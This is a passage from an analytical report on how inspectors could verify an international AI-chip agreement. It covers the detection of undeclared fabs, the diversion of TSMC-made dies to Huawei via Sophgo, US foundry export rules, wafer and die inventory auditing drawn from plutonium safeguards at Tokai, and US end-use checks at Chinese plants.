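Sales figures are a poor guide to present capacity, however, because Chinese companies stockpile machines. Patel and colleagues say that some ordered years' worth of equipment when they expected new controls. Companies can also import machines through third countries, and domestically made machines never pass through customs. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that SemiAnalysis says Huawei created to copy foreign machines, had raised $2.8 billion by September 2025. An agreement that relied on import records would become less effective as companies like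 SiCarrier improved.

Inspectors may learn more about which machines are running from spare parts and repairs. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* argues that if the United States cut off both sales and servicing, existing Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped, if not unusable, within six months. If that is right, a working fab must regularly order parts or receive visits from service engineers. Toolmakers could report these orders and visits to an inspecting body, and would also know if a machine had moved to a different building.

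Electricity use is better for confirming that a plant is running than for finding out what it makes. Wasil and colleagues propose energy monitoring for data centres, where power is closely related to the amount of computing, but warn that even there it may detect only large violations. The relationship is looser in a fab, because ventilation and cooling use a lot of power whatever the fab is making. A sudden rise in consumption at a supposedly empty building would be suspicious, but a switch from phone processors to AI chips would barely change it.

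Hiring can expose a project that leaves no other public trace. Fabs need engineers with rare skills, and employers may name the type of machine, the process and the town in job advertisements. Patel and colleagues attribute part of CXMT's progress to engineers it hired from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and those companies presumably noticed them leaving. But a company could also move experienced staff to a new plant from an existing one, and it might not need to advertise. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei employees work in the fabs dedicated to the company.

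Some of those employees might be willing to report a violation. Wasil and colleagues suggest offering legal protection, anonymous channels and financial rewards, citing an American programme under which people who report securities fraud receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. An insider could reveal what the plant makes and for whom, which satellite images can't show. A state could still try to stop employees from contacting anyone abroad.

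All of these methods work best on large plants, but a small one could still matter. A line that started only 100 wafers a month would print about 76,000 H100-sized dies in a year, and even at a yield of 12 per cent, about 9,000 of them would work. The line would use less than a four-hundredth of the wafers that Patel and colleagues attribute to SMIC, so satellite images and electricity data would probably not reveal it inside a larger fab. A register of machines would be more likely to expose it, because the line would still need at least one machine of nearly every type.

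## How chips made by TSMC reached Huawei

Huawei has also obtained AI dies from a publicly known fab. In October 2024, news emerged that some of its Ascend processors contained dies from TSMC, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had made the dies to fill an order from another Chinese company, which press reports identified as Sophgo. The problem for an inspector is that chips can appear to be lawfully made, leave the fab with proper papers, and then reach someone who is not allowed to have them.

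### From the ban to the teardown

In 2020, the US Department of Commerce barred foundries everywhere from using American technology to make Huawei's chips without a licence. TSMC had made Huawei's first Ascend 910, but says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. The ban did not cover Sophgo, a real business that designed its own AI chips and had ties to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines.

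TechInsights exposed the diversion by taking apart an Ascend 910B. In a teardown, a laboratory opens the package, photographs the die, and measures its transistors and wiring. Foundries build these slightly differently, so the measurements can identify the manufacturer, but not the customer. TechInsights told TSMC its findings, and TSMC informed the Commerce Department. Reuters reported that the die matched one Sophgo had ordered and that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a report to prove this.

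Within weeks, in November 2024, the American government ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, according to Reuters. Two months later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced new rules for foundries in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). On the same day, it added 16 more organisations in China and Singapore to the Entity List, including Sophgo.

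An inspecting body could trace chips the same way the die was traced to Sophgo. A foundry can compare a die found anywhere with everything it has printed. If inspectors kept an image of every approved AI die, they could match a diverted chip to its original order. But they would first need to obtain a diverted chip, and by then the other dies might be long gone. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had also found TSMC dies in the newer Ascend 910C. TSMC said they appeared to be the same dies as in the earlier case and not new production.

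### How many dies

Estimates of how much Huawei obtained from TSMC have risen since the case became public. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had secured "thousands of leading edge wafers" from TSMC through Bitmain, Sophgo and many other Chinese design firms. They considered this a small amount compared with SMIC's output. In March 2025, CSIS cited government sources who put the number at more than 2 million dies. A month later, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters it was almost 3 million.

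These figures are hard to reconcile. If the dies were as large as those in the 910C, about 665 mm², a wafer would hold about 80, and ten thousand wafers would hold at most 800,000. Two million working dies would take about 25,000 wafers if every die worked, and about 42,000 at a yield of 60 per cent. If the later estimates are right, "thousands" of wafers was therefore too low. None of these estimates comes from TSMC's production records, which would settle the question.

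Even the lower of the two later figures, two million dies, would matter a great deal to an agreement on AI chips. A 910B uses one of these dies and is rated at about 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly a third of an Nvidia H100's rating. Two million 910Bs would therefore have the rated performance of about 650,000 H100s.

### What is established and what is alleged

It is well established that TSMC made dies that ended up in Huawei's processors, and there is good evidence that Sophgo ordered them. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, from August 2026, treats the link to Sophgo as settled.

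Sophgo's role is less certain. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on China, calls Sophgo a "front company" for Huawei and says Huawei got "millions" of dies through it. Sophgo has not withdrawn its denial, and no court appears to have tested either account. There may also have been another intermediary between the two companies.

No one has shown publicly that TSMC knew where the dies were going. The company says it follows the export rules and has cooperated with the Commerce Department. It has also told its shareholders that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about how its chips are finally used. TSMC has an interest in saying this, but BIS partly agrees. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS acknowledges that contracts could prohibit a foundry from analysing a customer's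 confidential design file, and that a chip's performance can be hard to judge from the file.

In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. Neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department seems to have announced one. The only known legal consequences so far are that Sophgo was added to the Entity List and other foundry customers became subject to the new rules.

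### What an inspector at the fab would have seen

An inspector in TSMC's fab could have run most of the checks proposed for an AI agreement and found nothing wrong. The hash of the layout would have matched the file the customer sent, and the masks would have printed that layout. There is no sign that TSMC miscounted the wafers or shipped them to an address not on the order.

Asking Sophgo to confirm the deliveries wouldn't have helped either. TSMC's shipping records may have been accurate, and if Sophgo was working for Huawei, it could have truthfully confirmed receiving every shipment and then passed the dies on.

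The design itself might have given the order away. American rules restrict AI chips partly by their total processing performance, which is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. For a chip that does its work in multiply-and-add units,

*total processing performance = 2 × units × clock rate in GHz × bit length ÷ 1,000*

A chip with 80,000 such units, a clock rate of 2 GHz and 16-bit numbers scores 5,120, which is above the main American limit of 4,800. The 910B also scores 5,120, based on its usual performance figure. Such a die would have needed a licence to go to any company in China, whether or not Huawei was involved.

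An inspector could count the units in the layout but would have to trust the customer about the clock rate, because the same chip can run at different speeds. At 1.5 GHz, the chip in the example would score only 3,840. An inspector would therefore do better to use the highest score the design could plausibly reach than the advertised one.

### Checks that might have caught the order

Inspectors would check whether a chip's design fits the use the customer declared. Large blocks of matrix circuits would be out of place in a bitcoin-mining chip, for example. This check would not have been enough with Sophgo, because the company really did design AI chips.

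Comparing Sophgo's design with older ones might have worked better. TSMC had made the first Ascend 910, so it presumably still had Huawei's layout. Designers often reuse blocks from one generation to the next, and software could have searched Sophgo's file for blocks that resembled Huawei's. A hash could not reveal such a partial match. Foundries promise customers not to use their designs for other purposes, so an agreement would have to authorise the search, perhaps on a computer that reports only whether it found a match.

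Inspectors could also ask whether the customer plausibly needs so many chips. A customer that orders 2 million large AI dies should be able to name the servers they will go into and the companies that will buy those servers. Faking buyers on that scale would take a lot of paperwork, and inspectors could visit a few of them. They could also check who owns the customer and where its money comes from, although a company can pass an ownership check while acting for someone else under a private contract.

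The packaging plant would probably have been the most reliable place to catch the diversion. Whoever received the dies had to mount them beside high-bandwidth memory in a package made for Huawei's processor, and an inspector there could have seen whose product it was. For this to work, fabs must be required to ship AI dies only to declared packaging plants that admit inspectors. The draft agreement's chip tracking would cover this step.

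For these checks, inspectors have to leave the production line and examine contracts, company registers and other firms' factories. Semiconductor engineers alone would be badly prepared for this work, so the inspection body would probably also need some accountants and customs investigators.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed its performance limit, and foundries had no guidance for those. The Ascend die may well have fallen into this gap. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes with a seven-nanometre process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 mm². At the same density, the Ascend's 665 mm² die would have about 44 billion. The rule's other criterion, high-bandwidth memory, is also not yet attached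 when a die leaves the fab.

The 2025 rule puts the burden of proof on the factories. As WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains, when a fab or packaging company wants to export an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip is a restricted one meant for data centres. The presumption covers chips made with 16-nanometre and finer processes, which includes a great many phone and computer processors. The exporter can overcome it in three ways:

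- **The designer is approved or authorised.** BIS approved 33 designers at the start, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. Others could be "authorised" if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, had no parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, and agreed to supply information about themselves.
- **The fab packages the chip itself.** It must do this outside China and the other embargoed countries, and confirm that the finished product stays below a transistor limit.
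- **An approved packaging company confirms the count.** The first list had 24 such companies, among them Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC.

The original limit was 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, it was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A factory doesn't have to count anything, because the rule uses an approximation:

*transistors ≈ transistors per mm² × die area, added up over all the dies in the package*

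The foundry knows the density of its own process and can measure the die, so it can estimate the transistor count without the customer's design file. BIS chose the process and the transistor count as its tests because companies can verify them, whereas for performance they often have to rely on what the customer tells them. The total across all dies in a package matters because a customer could order small dies and have another company combine them. Two dies with 20 billion transistors each are under the limit separately but over it when packaged together. The fab can't know how many dies will share a package, so the final transistor count has to come from the packaging plant.

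A treaty body could use this formula almost unchanged to decide which chips need closer inspection. It would flag many chips unrelated to AI, but clearing those is easier than finding an AI chip that it missed.

BIS also requires the foundry to fill in a vetting form about authorised designers. The form covers whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether anyone involved is on an American sanctions or export-control list, and whether there are warning signs, such as somebody who seems to be paying too much or a freight company listed as the final destination. If the foundry can't resolve a suspicious answer, it has to investigate before it goes ahead. Every quarter it sends BIS the forms, along with the name and quantity of each restricted product it sold for these designers. BIS put this duty on the foundries partly because few of them can make such chips.

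Under this rule, TSMC would almost certainly have needed a licence for Sophgo's dies, because Sophgo has its headquarters in China and so could not be an approved or authorised designer, and because 44 billion transistors is well over the limit. The rule is weaker against a company set up in a friendly country on Huawei's behalf, since it could claim authorised status and would itself answer the foundry's questions.

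The authorised status was meant to become harder to get from 13 April 2026, when a designer would also have had to apply for full approval and its temporary status would have run out 180 days after it applied. A few days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. BIS wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. It expected the delay to lead to 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. An inspectorate that had to approve every customer of every advanced fab would probably face a similar backlog.

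### The dispute over enforcement

In August 2026, Moolenaar wrote a letter demanding that the government enforce the foundry rule. He argued that it had become unclear whether companies like TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. Tom's Hardware attributes the confusion to an announcement in May 2025 that the Trump administration would not enforce the rule.

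That seems slightly wrong. According to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), the announcement concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate regulation that would have required licences for AI chips going almost anywhere in the world. BIS was still amending the foundry rule in April 2026, which suggests it hadn't given the rule up.

But Moolenaar had a point, because the foundry rule relied on the diffusion rule. The foundry rule determined which chips BIS would presume to be restricted, while the diffusion rule required a licence for them worldwide. Once BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, a foundry could argue that a die going to a designer in Malaysia, say, needed no licence even if BIS presumed it to be restricted. A company that wanted to supply Huawei through a third country would have looked for this kind of gap.

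In January 2025, the government said its controls had been effective but had "not entirely prevented" diversion. It also presented the foundry rule as help for industry, since companies had asked for clearer instructions on how to check a chip's performance. But in March 2025, SIA (2025), the trade association of the American chip industry, sent BIS comments and questions about specific provisions of the rule.

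### The rule of November 2026

The government closed much of the gap three months after Moolenaar's letter. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally repeals the diffusion rule but keeps and tightens the controls on foundries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that fabs and packaging companies now need a licence to send certain AI chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised.

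The new rule leaves such designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) notes that the options now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. According to the Korean newspaper ETNews, the US government has sharply restricted the option of using approved packaging companies, to stop Chinese firms from buying advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. The change makes sense after the Sophgo case, because a packaging company can confirm how many transistors a product has without knowing who is behind the order.

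BIS has also taken a broad view of who counts as the customer. It says that an older control on AI hardware "for an entity" based in China has always covered purchases on that entity's behalf, including indirect ones, and that companies that read the control more narrowly should report their own violations. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's claims about past deals as contestable. It would be better for a treaty's original text to define who counts as the customer, since the host state would otherwise argue that its companies had followed the rules as written.

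Much of the burden falls on companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot become authorised, so those without full approval face immediate disruption. ETNews reports worries that the rule will hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies. Industry has until 19 January 2027 to comment. BIS could presumably reduce the damage by approving legitimate designers faster, but that would take more staff.

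An international agreement could copy the transistor test and the quarterly reports, but probably not the lists of trusted companies. Most of the designers that BIS first approved are American, and none is Chinese. China would be unlikely to join an agreement under which its own designers could never qualify. The inspecting body would have to judge designers by whether they let inspectors track their chips, regardless of where the designers are based.

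The rules also depend heavily on statements by the companies that make the chips. This is reasonable for the United States, which can fine a foundry or cut off its supply of American technology if it lies. BIS is also threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. An inspecting body would have fewer penalties, so it would need to check the statements itself. TSMC can make a die, package it and confirm its transistor count, and then there may be no other company whose records could contradict a false figure.

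## Auditing wafer inventories, with lessons from a plutonium plant

Even when a single company keeps all the records, they may contradict each other or the actual stock. Nuclear inspectors have looked for such contradictions for decades. One well-documented case is a plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, which dissolved spent fuel from power stations to extract the plutonium. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that the government had admitted the plant had recovered 206 kg less than expected since it opened in 1977. Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) put the shortfall at about 25 times the 8 kg that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

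Two months later, the government cut the figure to 59 kg. By then the plant had processed 1,003 tonnes of fuel and extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

In *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), Japan's science ministry (MEXT) explained how the gap arose. The power stations had used computer models of their reactors to calculate how much plutonium was in the fuel they sent. The plant had dissolved the fuel and measured how much plutonium reached a tank. The missing 206 kg was the difference between these two figures, so nobody had ever measured it.

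### Where the plutonium went

A working group from the Japanese government, the IAEA and the plant's operator traced 147 kg to three causes. The largest amount, 106 kg, was in liquid waste. Staff had washed a filter that caught undissolved residue, and the washings bypassed the measuring tank on their way to the waste tanks. Another 29 kg had decayed into other elements while the fuel was in storage, a loss the accounts had ignored until 1994. The last 12 kg had stuck to the metal tubes that once held the fuel. The operator measured it with a neutron detector developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and according to JAEA's *Contributions to Safeguards and Further Efficiency*, the system can run unattended.

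Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, and the IAEA's own safeguards glossary gives him some support. It lists an expected error of 1 per cent for the accounts of a plutonium reprocessing plant, but 25 per cent for those of a separate waste store. If an error of 25 per cent applied to the 106 kg in the waste, the true amount could easily be higher or lower by 26 kg, which is enough plutonium for more than three bombs.

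Before the revised figures came out, the IAEA had already concluded that nobody had diverted any plutonium. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said in January 2003 that it "remains confident" in that conclusion, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The agency can't have relied on the accounts alone, because they did not yet add up. MEXT's report mentions seals and cameras, inspections, checks of the plant's design, and visits to look for undeclared activity.

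The IAEA also confirmed the revised gap. MEXT considered 59 kg, about 0.9 per cent of the plutonium processed, reasonable given the errors in the measurements and calculations. But random errors of 1 per cent in each year's accounts would mostly have cancelled out over 25 years, typically leaving a gap of about 14 kg. A gap of 59 kg suggests errors in the same direction year after year. The reactor models may have consistently overestimated the plutonium in the fuel, and MEXT lists errors in those models among the causes.

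Inspectors' own measurements helped expose the problem with the waste. In 1996, the IAEA and Japan agreed on random sampling of the waste tanks, and in 1998 the agency told Japan that its results differed from the operator's declarations. The public learned of the gap only in 2003. MEXT acknowledged that the correction had taken too long and promised to respond faster in future.

### The material balance

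To audit a plant's stock, inspectors draw up a material balance for a fixed period:

*unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

"Shipments" here includes everything that leaves the accounts, such as waste and scrap. If a store starts the year with 100 drums, receives 50, ships 40 and then has 108 on its shelves, two drums are missing.

The result means different things for items and for bulk material. People can count items, such as drums and sealed fuel rods, exactly, so the difference should be zero. The IAEA investigates any other result as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake. People have to weigh or sample bulk material, such as liquids and powders, and some of it sticks to the equipment, so the IAEA expects a difference even if nobody has taken anything. A plant can also have more material than expected. CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory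 for 2005*, from a Japanese group that monitors the nuclear industry, shows the Tokai plant with 0.6 kg more plutonium than it should have had.

Measurement error limits how small a loss inspectors can detect. Suppose the difference has a standard error of σ when nothing is missing. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors should raise an alarm only when the difference exceeds 1.645σ. For a real loss to have a 95 per cent chance of setting off that alarm, it must be another 1.645σ larger. This gives the formula that Lyman quotes:

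*smallest loss reliably detected = 3.29 × relative error × amount processed*

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) considers a plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent. It puts the smallest diversion that the plant's accounting could reliably detect at 246 kg of plutonium, enough for more than 30 bombs.

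Inspectors could catch smaller losses by lowering the alarm threshold, but they would raise more false alarms. Kuperman and his co-authors warn that operators who hear too many false alarms may ignore all alarms or switch the system off. If inspectors instead wait until they are sure, their warning may come too late.

### A balance for wafers

Chip inspectors have an easier job than plutonium inspectors because they can count wafers and dies as whole items, whereas some plutonium can be lost in pipes. But sawing and packaging each turn one kind of item into another, so inspectors need a separate balance on each side of these steps. The number of items leaving one balance should match the number entering the next.

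The accounts begin with deliveries of blank wafers. Some go into production, and others become test wafers, which engineers use to check that the machines are working properly. Fabs often polish test wafers and use them again, so inspectors would also have to count wafers that return from polishing. Otherwise a fab could have more blanks than the accounts show.

This balance has to cover the whole fab, because the same blank wafers can become AI chips or phone processors. If inspectors saw only the AI chip accounts, those accounts could balance even though some AI wafers had been recorded as phone wafers. Under managed access, the fab might let inspectors count all the wafers but examine the designs of only a few.

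Taking stock is much less disruptive in a fab than in a nuclear plant. Kuperman and colleagues estimate that a large nuclear plant needs about a week to clean out its equipment, measure everything and resolve anomalies, which makes weekly stocktaking impractical. In a fab, tracking software already lists the location of every sealed carrier. Inspectors could copy the list without warning and immediately open some of the carriers to check whether they held the right wafers.

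Somebody still has to compare the inventory figures regularly. At the British reprocessing plant THORP, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the building. The plant's accountants noticed a discrepancy only eight months after the leak began. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the operator and European inspectors had claimed in 2001 that the plant had a fully working near-real-time accounting system.

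The opening stock may be the least reliable number in the first year's accounts. The operator of a closed plutonium fuel plant at Cadarache in France had expected a cleanout to recover about 8 kg of plutonium. After workers began cleaning out the plant, they collected 22 kg, and the French atomic energy commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. A chip company may similarly have trays of old dies, engineering samples and customer returns that nobody has counted for years. Any die left out of the opening stock can later be removed without affecting the balance.

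### A worked example

Suppose a fab sends 120,000 finished wafers a year to the tester. If each has room for 63 dies the size of Nvidia's H100, the year's wafers have 7.56 million die sites. The inspectors know how many wafers the fab finished and how many chips the packaging plant made, but they have to estimate the yield.

The fab reports a yield of 58 per cent, which would mean 4,384,800 working dies. The inspectors think it could be as high as 60 per cent, or 4,536,000. The two percentage points of doubt amount to

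*0.02 × 7,560,000 = 151,200 dies*

so about 151,000 working dies might exist that nobody can account for. Sampling would reduce the doubt only slowly. If the yield varied by around ten percentage points from wafer to wafer, a random sample of 100 wafers would still leave a margin of about two points either way. That corresponds to a standard error of about one point, so by the same formula as for plutonium, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would be about 249,000 dies.

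An error that repeats every year, as at Tokai, would be even worse. If the fab understated its yield by two points for five years, the unexplained dies would total 756,000.

The inspectors can avoid most of this problem by counting every die, working or not. Then they don't need to know the yield, because every die site on a finished wafer must end up as a packaged chip, a die in storage or a destroyed reject. The table shows what a year's accounts might look like, with invented numbers.

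| Balance | Opening stock | Added | Removed | Closing stock | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | 15,000 | 130,000 received | 122,000 started, 9,000 used as test wafers | 14,000 | 0 |
| Wafers in production | 30,000 | 122,000 started | 120,000 finished, 1,960 scrapped | 30,000 | 40 |
| Dies | 400,000 | 7,560,000 on finished wafers | 4,450,000 packaged, 3,000,000 destroyed | 509,700 | 300 |

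The number of unexplained dies has fallen from 151,200 to 300. The 40 missing wafers now matter more, although they would fit in two carriers. They have room for 2,520 dies. At a 60 per cent yield, about 1,500 of those would work, which is enough to break the draft agreement's training limit.

The inspectors can also trace each of the 40 missing wafers by its serial number, which is impossible with plutonium. The tracking log should show which machine last handled each wafer and when, so the inspectors can ask the people on that shift what happened to it.

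Some gaps will have innocent causes. Wafers break inside machines, technicians forget to record scrapped wafers, and dies crack under the saw. The agreement would need to set a threshold above which the fab must explain a gap, and a deadline for the explanation.

Without a deadline, disputes can drag on. By 1994, a plutonium fuel plant next to the Tokai reprocessing plant had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, most of it presumably dust inside the sealed boxes where staff handled the material. Because the detector used to measure the dust had an error of about 15 per cent, the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. It wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator resisted until an American pressure group made the dispute public. The clean-up and new equipment cost $100 million and took until late 1996, and even then the operator said only that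 less than 10 kg was still unaccounted for. Searching a fab for a few missing wafers should be far cheaper, but the operator might still object if the search stopped production.

### Rejected dies

In the example, about three million dies a year fail their tests. These dies are the easiest to lose track of, because the company has little use for them. Most of the explained shortfall at Tokai was also in the waste.

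Inspectors need to count the rejects before the plant destroys them, because shredding turns countable items into bulk material. A full-thickness die of the H100's size weighs about 1.5 grams, so three million would weigh roughly 4.4 tonnes. A 1 per cent error in the fragments' weight would correspond to 30,000 dies. Plants also often grind wafers thinner before cutting them, which makes it harder to convert weight into a number of dies.

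Packaging plants usually handle dies in a way that makes them easier to count. Before sawing a wafer, workers stick it to a sheet of tape in a metal frame, and the tape holds the dies in place after the cut. A machine then reads the test map and picks off the good dies, leaving the failed ones on the tape. A photograph of the frame should therefore show gaps where the map lists working dies and silicon where it lists failures. Software could check every frame this way at little cost.

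The plant could then keep the frames in a locked store under the inspecting body's seals. The IAEA uses seals in a similar way to isolate material until someone can measure it. On the next visit, the inspectors would open the store and check some of the frames against their photographs. They should also look closely at a few dies, to make sure they are the rejected AI dies and not pieces of a cheaper product, before they watch the plant shred the dies.

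Destroying all the rejects under supervision also makes the fab's test results less important. If a fab secretly marked working dies as failures, they would stay on the tape and be shredded with the rest. The inspectors would not need to know whether the test results were accurate, as long as every die on the map was packaged, in storage or destroyed in front of them.

Partly working dies complicate this. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 processor blocks, but the main version uses only 132, so a die can have faulty blocks and still sell at full price. A cheaper version uses 114. Whether a die counts as a failure therefore depends partly on what the company wants to sell. If it introduces a product that needs only 100 working blocks, it can sell some of the dies it rejected the year before.

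A state might want dies that no company would sell. If one in ten of the 3.024 million failed dies in the example had half of its circuits working, those dies would have as much computing power as about 151,000 perfect ones. That is as large as the gap created by an uncertainty of two percentage points in yield. It would be safest to count every die as working until inspectors have seen it destroyed, as the draft agreement does for broken chips. Companies would object, because engineers study failed dies to improve the process and managers may want to keep some for later products. The agreement could let companies keep failed dies for these purposes if the dies stayed in the accounts as stock.

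The IAEA's experience with scrap suggests that a company should sort its rejects before the pile gets too large. In the mid-1990s, the Tokai site had 100 to 150 kg of plutonium in scrap, according to press reports that Kuperman and colleagues cite. Much of the scrap was so impure that measurements were off by 10 to 50 per cent, and in 1998 the operator agreed to a five-year programme to make it more uniform. Loose dies from several products, mixed in unlabelled boxes, would be similarly hard to account for.

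### Comparing the records

The IAEA distinguishes a plant's accounting records, which list how much material it has and where, from its operating records, which describe how the plant ran. Inspectors compare the two with each other and with original documents such as delivery receipts. A fab has equivalents of all these documents.

| Record | What it counts | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
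| Factory tracking log | Wafers in each carrier and the steps they went through | Exposure counters on the lithography machines |
| Test map | Working and failed dies on each wafer | Photographs of the frames after picking |
| Chip identifiers | The wafer and position each chip came from | Chips in declared data centres |
| Purchases of blank wafers | Wafers entering the fab | The wafer makers' sales records |
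| Purchases of chemicals and gases | Roughly how many wafers the fab processed | The tracking log |

Chip identifiers may be the most useful of these. Many chips have a number burned into their fuses that gives the production batch, the wafer and the position on it. If inspectors find a chip in a data centre that the wafer's test map lists as a destroyed reject, either the map or the destruction record is wrong. Two chips with the same number would also be suspicious. The check is weaker if the host state controls the equipment that writes the numbers, since it could give an unrecorded chip a valid-looking number.

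Inspectors can learn more from some material purchases than from others. Blank wafers are items, so the supplier's count should match the fab's exactly. Chemicals are bulk material. If the amount of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing, varied by 5 per cent per wafer, a wafer count estimated from photoresist purchases could be wrong by 6,000 wafers a year, enough for 378,000 dies. Inspectors could therefore use these purchases to detect a large second production line, but not a few missing carriers.

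Inspectors also have to check that each number in the balance comes from its own count. If a fab calculates its scrap by subtracting finished wafers from wafers started, the balance will always be zero, because any missing wafer is counted as scrap.

### False records and unrecorded production

The accounts can balance to zero even if the records are false, because a host state that controlled the fab, the test floor and the packaging plant could change all their records to match. To look for falsified data, the IAEA independently checks at least some of the figures that operators supply, and chip inspectors would have to do the same.

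An unrecorded wafer is even harder to find. It does not appear in the opening stock, receipts, shipments or closing stock, so it does not affect the difference between them. The same is true of everything made in an undeclared fab. Nuclear inspections once had this weakness too. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the IAEA's original system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, most notably in Iraq, which came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, which has had no known major failures since.

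Kuperman and colleagues are wary of relying too much on the newer methods. If the IAEA is satisfied that a country has no undeclared sites, it may relax some accounting checks at declared ones. They argue that this assumes both that the agency can find every secret plant and that no one could send diverted material abroad for processing. Under a chip agreement, a state could likewise send unrecorded dies to a packaging plant in another country, so the search for undeclared plants should not replace the audit of declared ones.

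Unrecorded wafers still use machines and materials, and inspectors can look for signs of that use. They could install their own counters on a few lithography machines and compare the number of exposures with the tracking log. A camera at the loading dock could count deliveries of blank wafers. Inspectors could put more cameras at the saw and over the picking machine, since every AI die has to pass both. None of these devices would need to record the chip's design.

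Who owns the equipment matters because an operator could tamper with shared instruments. Kuperman and colleagues see this risk at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, the successor to Tokai, where the IAEA shares a laboratory with the operator to save money. An inspecting body could test some wafers on its own tester and compare the resulting maps with the fab's, but probing a modern AI die requires custom equipment that the chip's designer would have to supply.

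A fab cannot tamper with a foreign supplier's sales records, so inspectors can check its accounts against them. If the fab recorded receiving 130,000 blank wafers but its suppliers shipped 140,000, inspectors know to look for another 10,000, enough for 630,000 dies. This check becomes weaker as countries build their own supply chains. China already has companies that make 300 mm wafers, so a Chinese fab and its supplier could both answer to the same government.

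## United States checks on chip plants in China

Fabs in China still buy many of their machines from American companies, and the US government uses this dependence to get its officials into some of the plants. These visits are the closest existing practice to foreign inspection of fabs. The officials check whether exported goods are where the seller said they would be and whether the recipient is using them as agreed. They do not count chips or compare masks with an approved design.

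### Plants that could import without a licence

American companies normally need a licence from BIS to sell controlled chipmaking equipment to a plant in China. In 2007, the United States created an exception, the validated end-user programme, for companies it considered trustworthy. Their suppliers could ship approved items to named plants without applying for a licence each time. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides who qualifies. The committee must vote unanimously to grant the status but can remove it by majority vote, according to CustomsMobile's copy of its procedures, *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*.

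Under the BIS rules for the programme, a company in China may use the goods only for civil purposes and only at plants it controls, and it needs permission to pass them on. The company and its suppliers must keep records of the shipments and let American officials review them, on site if the officials ask. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* also requires each applicant to describe its record-keeping system and sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews.

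These signatures left open whether China would let the officials in. *Export Controls* (2008), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that more than a year after the programme began, the Commerce Department had no specific agreement with the Chinese government for the reviews. The department was trying to use a classified understanding from 2004 instead, and its procedures for choosing which companies to review were still in draft. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until the department fixed both problems. The department disagreed, arguing that the 2004 understanding covered all export-control inspections in the country.

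The programme nearly collapsed at the end of 2008, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*. It recovered after China's Commerce Ministry agreed in early 2009 to allow site visits. A treaty on AI chips would need the host state's consent from the start, because a fab cannot issue visas to inspectors or overrule the local police.

In 2023, the Biden administration expanded the programme to let a few foreign chipmakers bring most American goods, software and technology into their Chinese fabs without a licence, according to a later BIS statement. Samsung and SK hynix had plants with validated status, as did TSMC in Nanjing. BIS does not appear to have published how many on-site reviews it did at these plants or what it found, so it is hard to judge how well the programme worked as a form of inspection.

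### Licences that limit the number of machines

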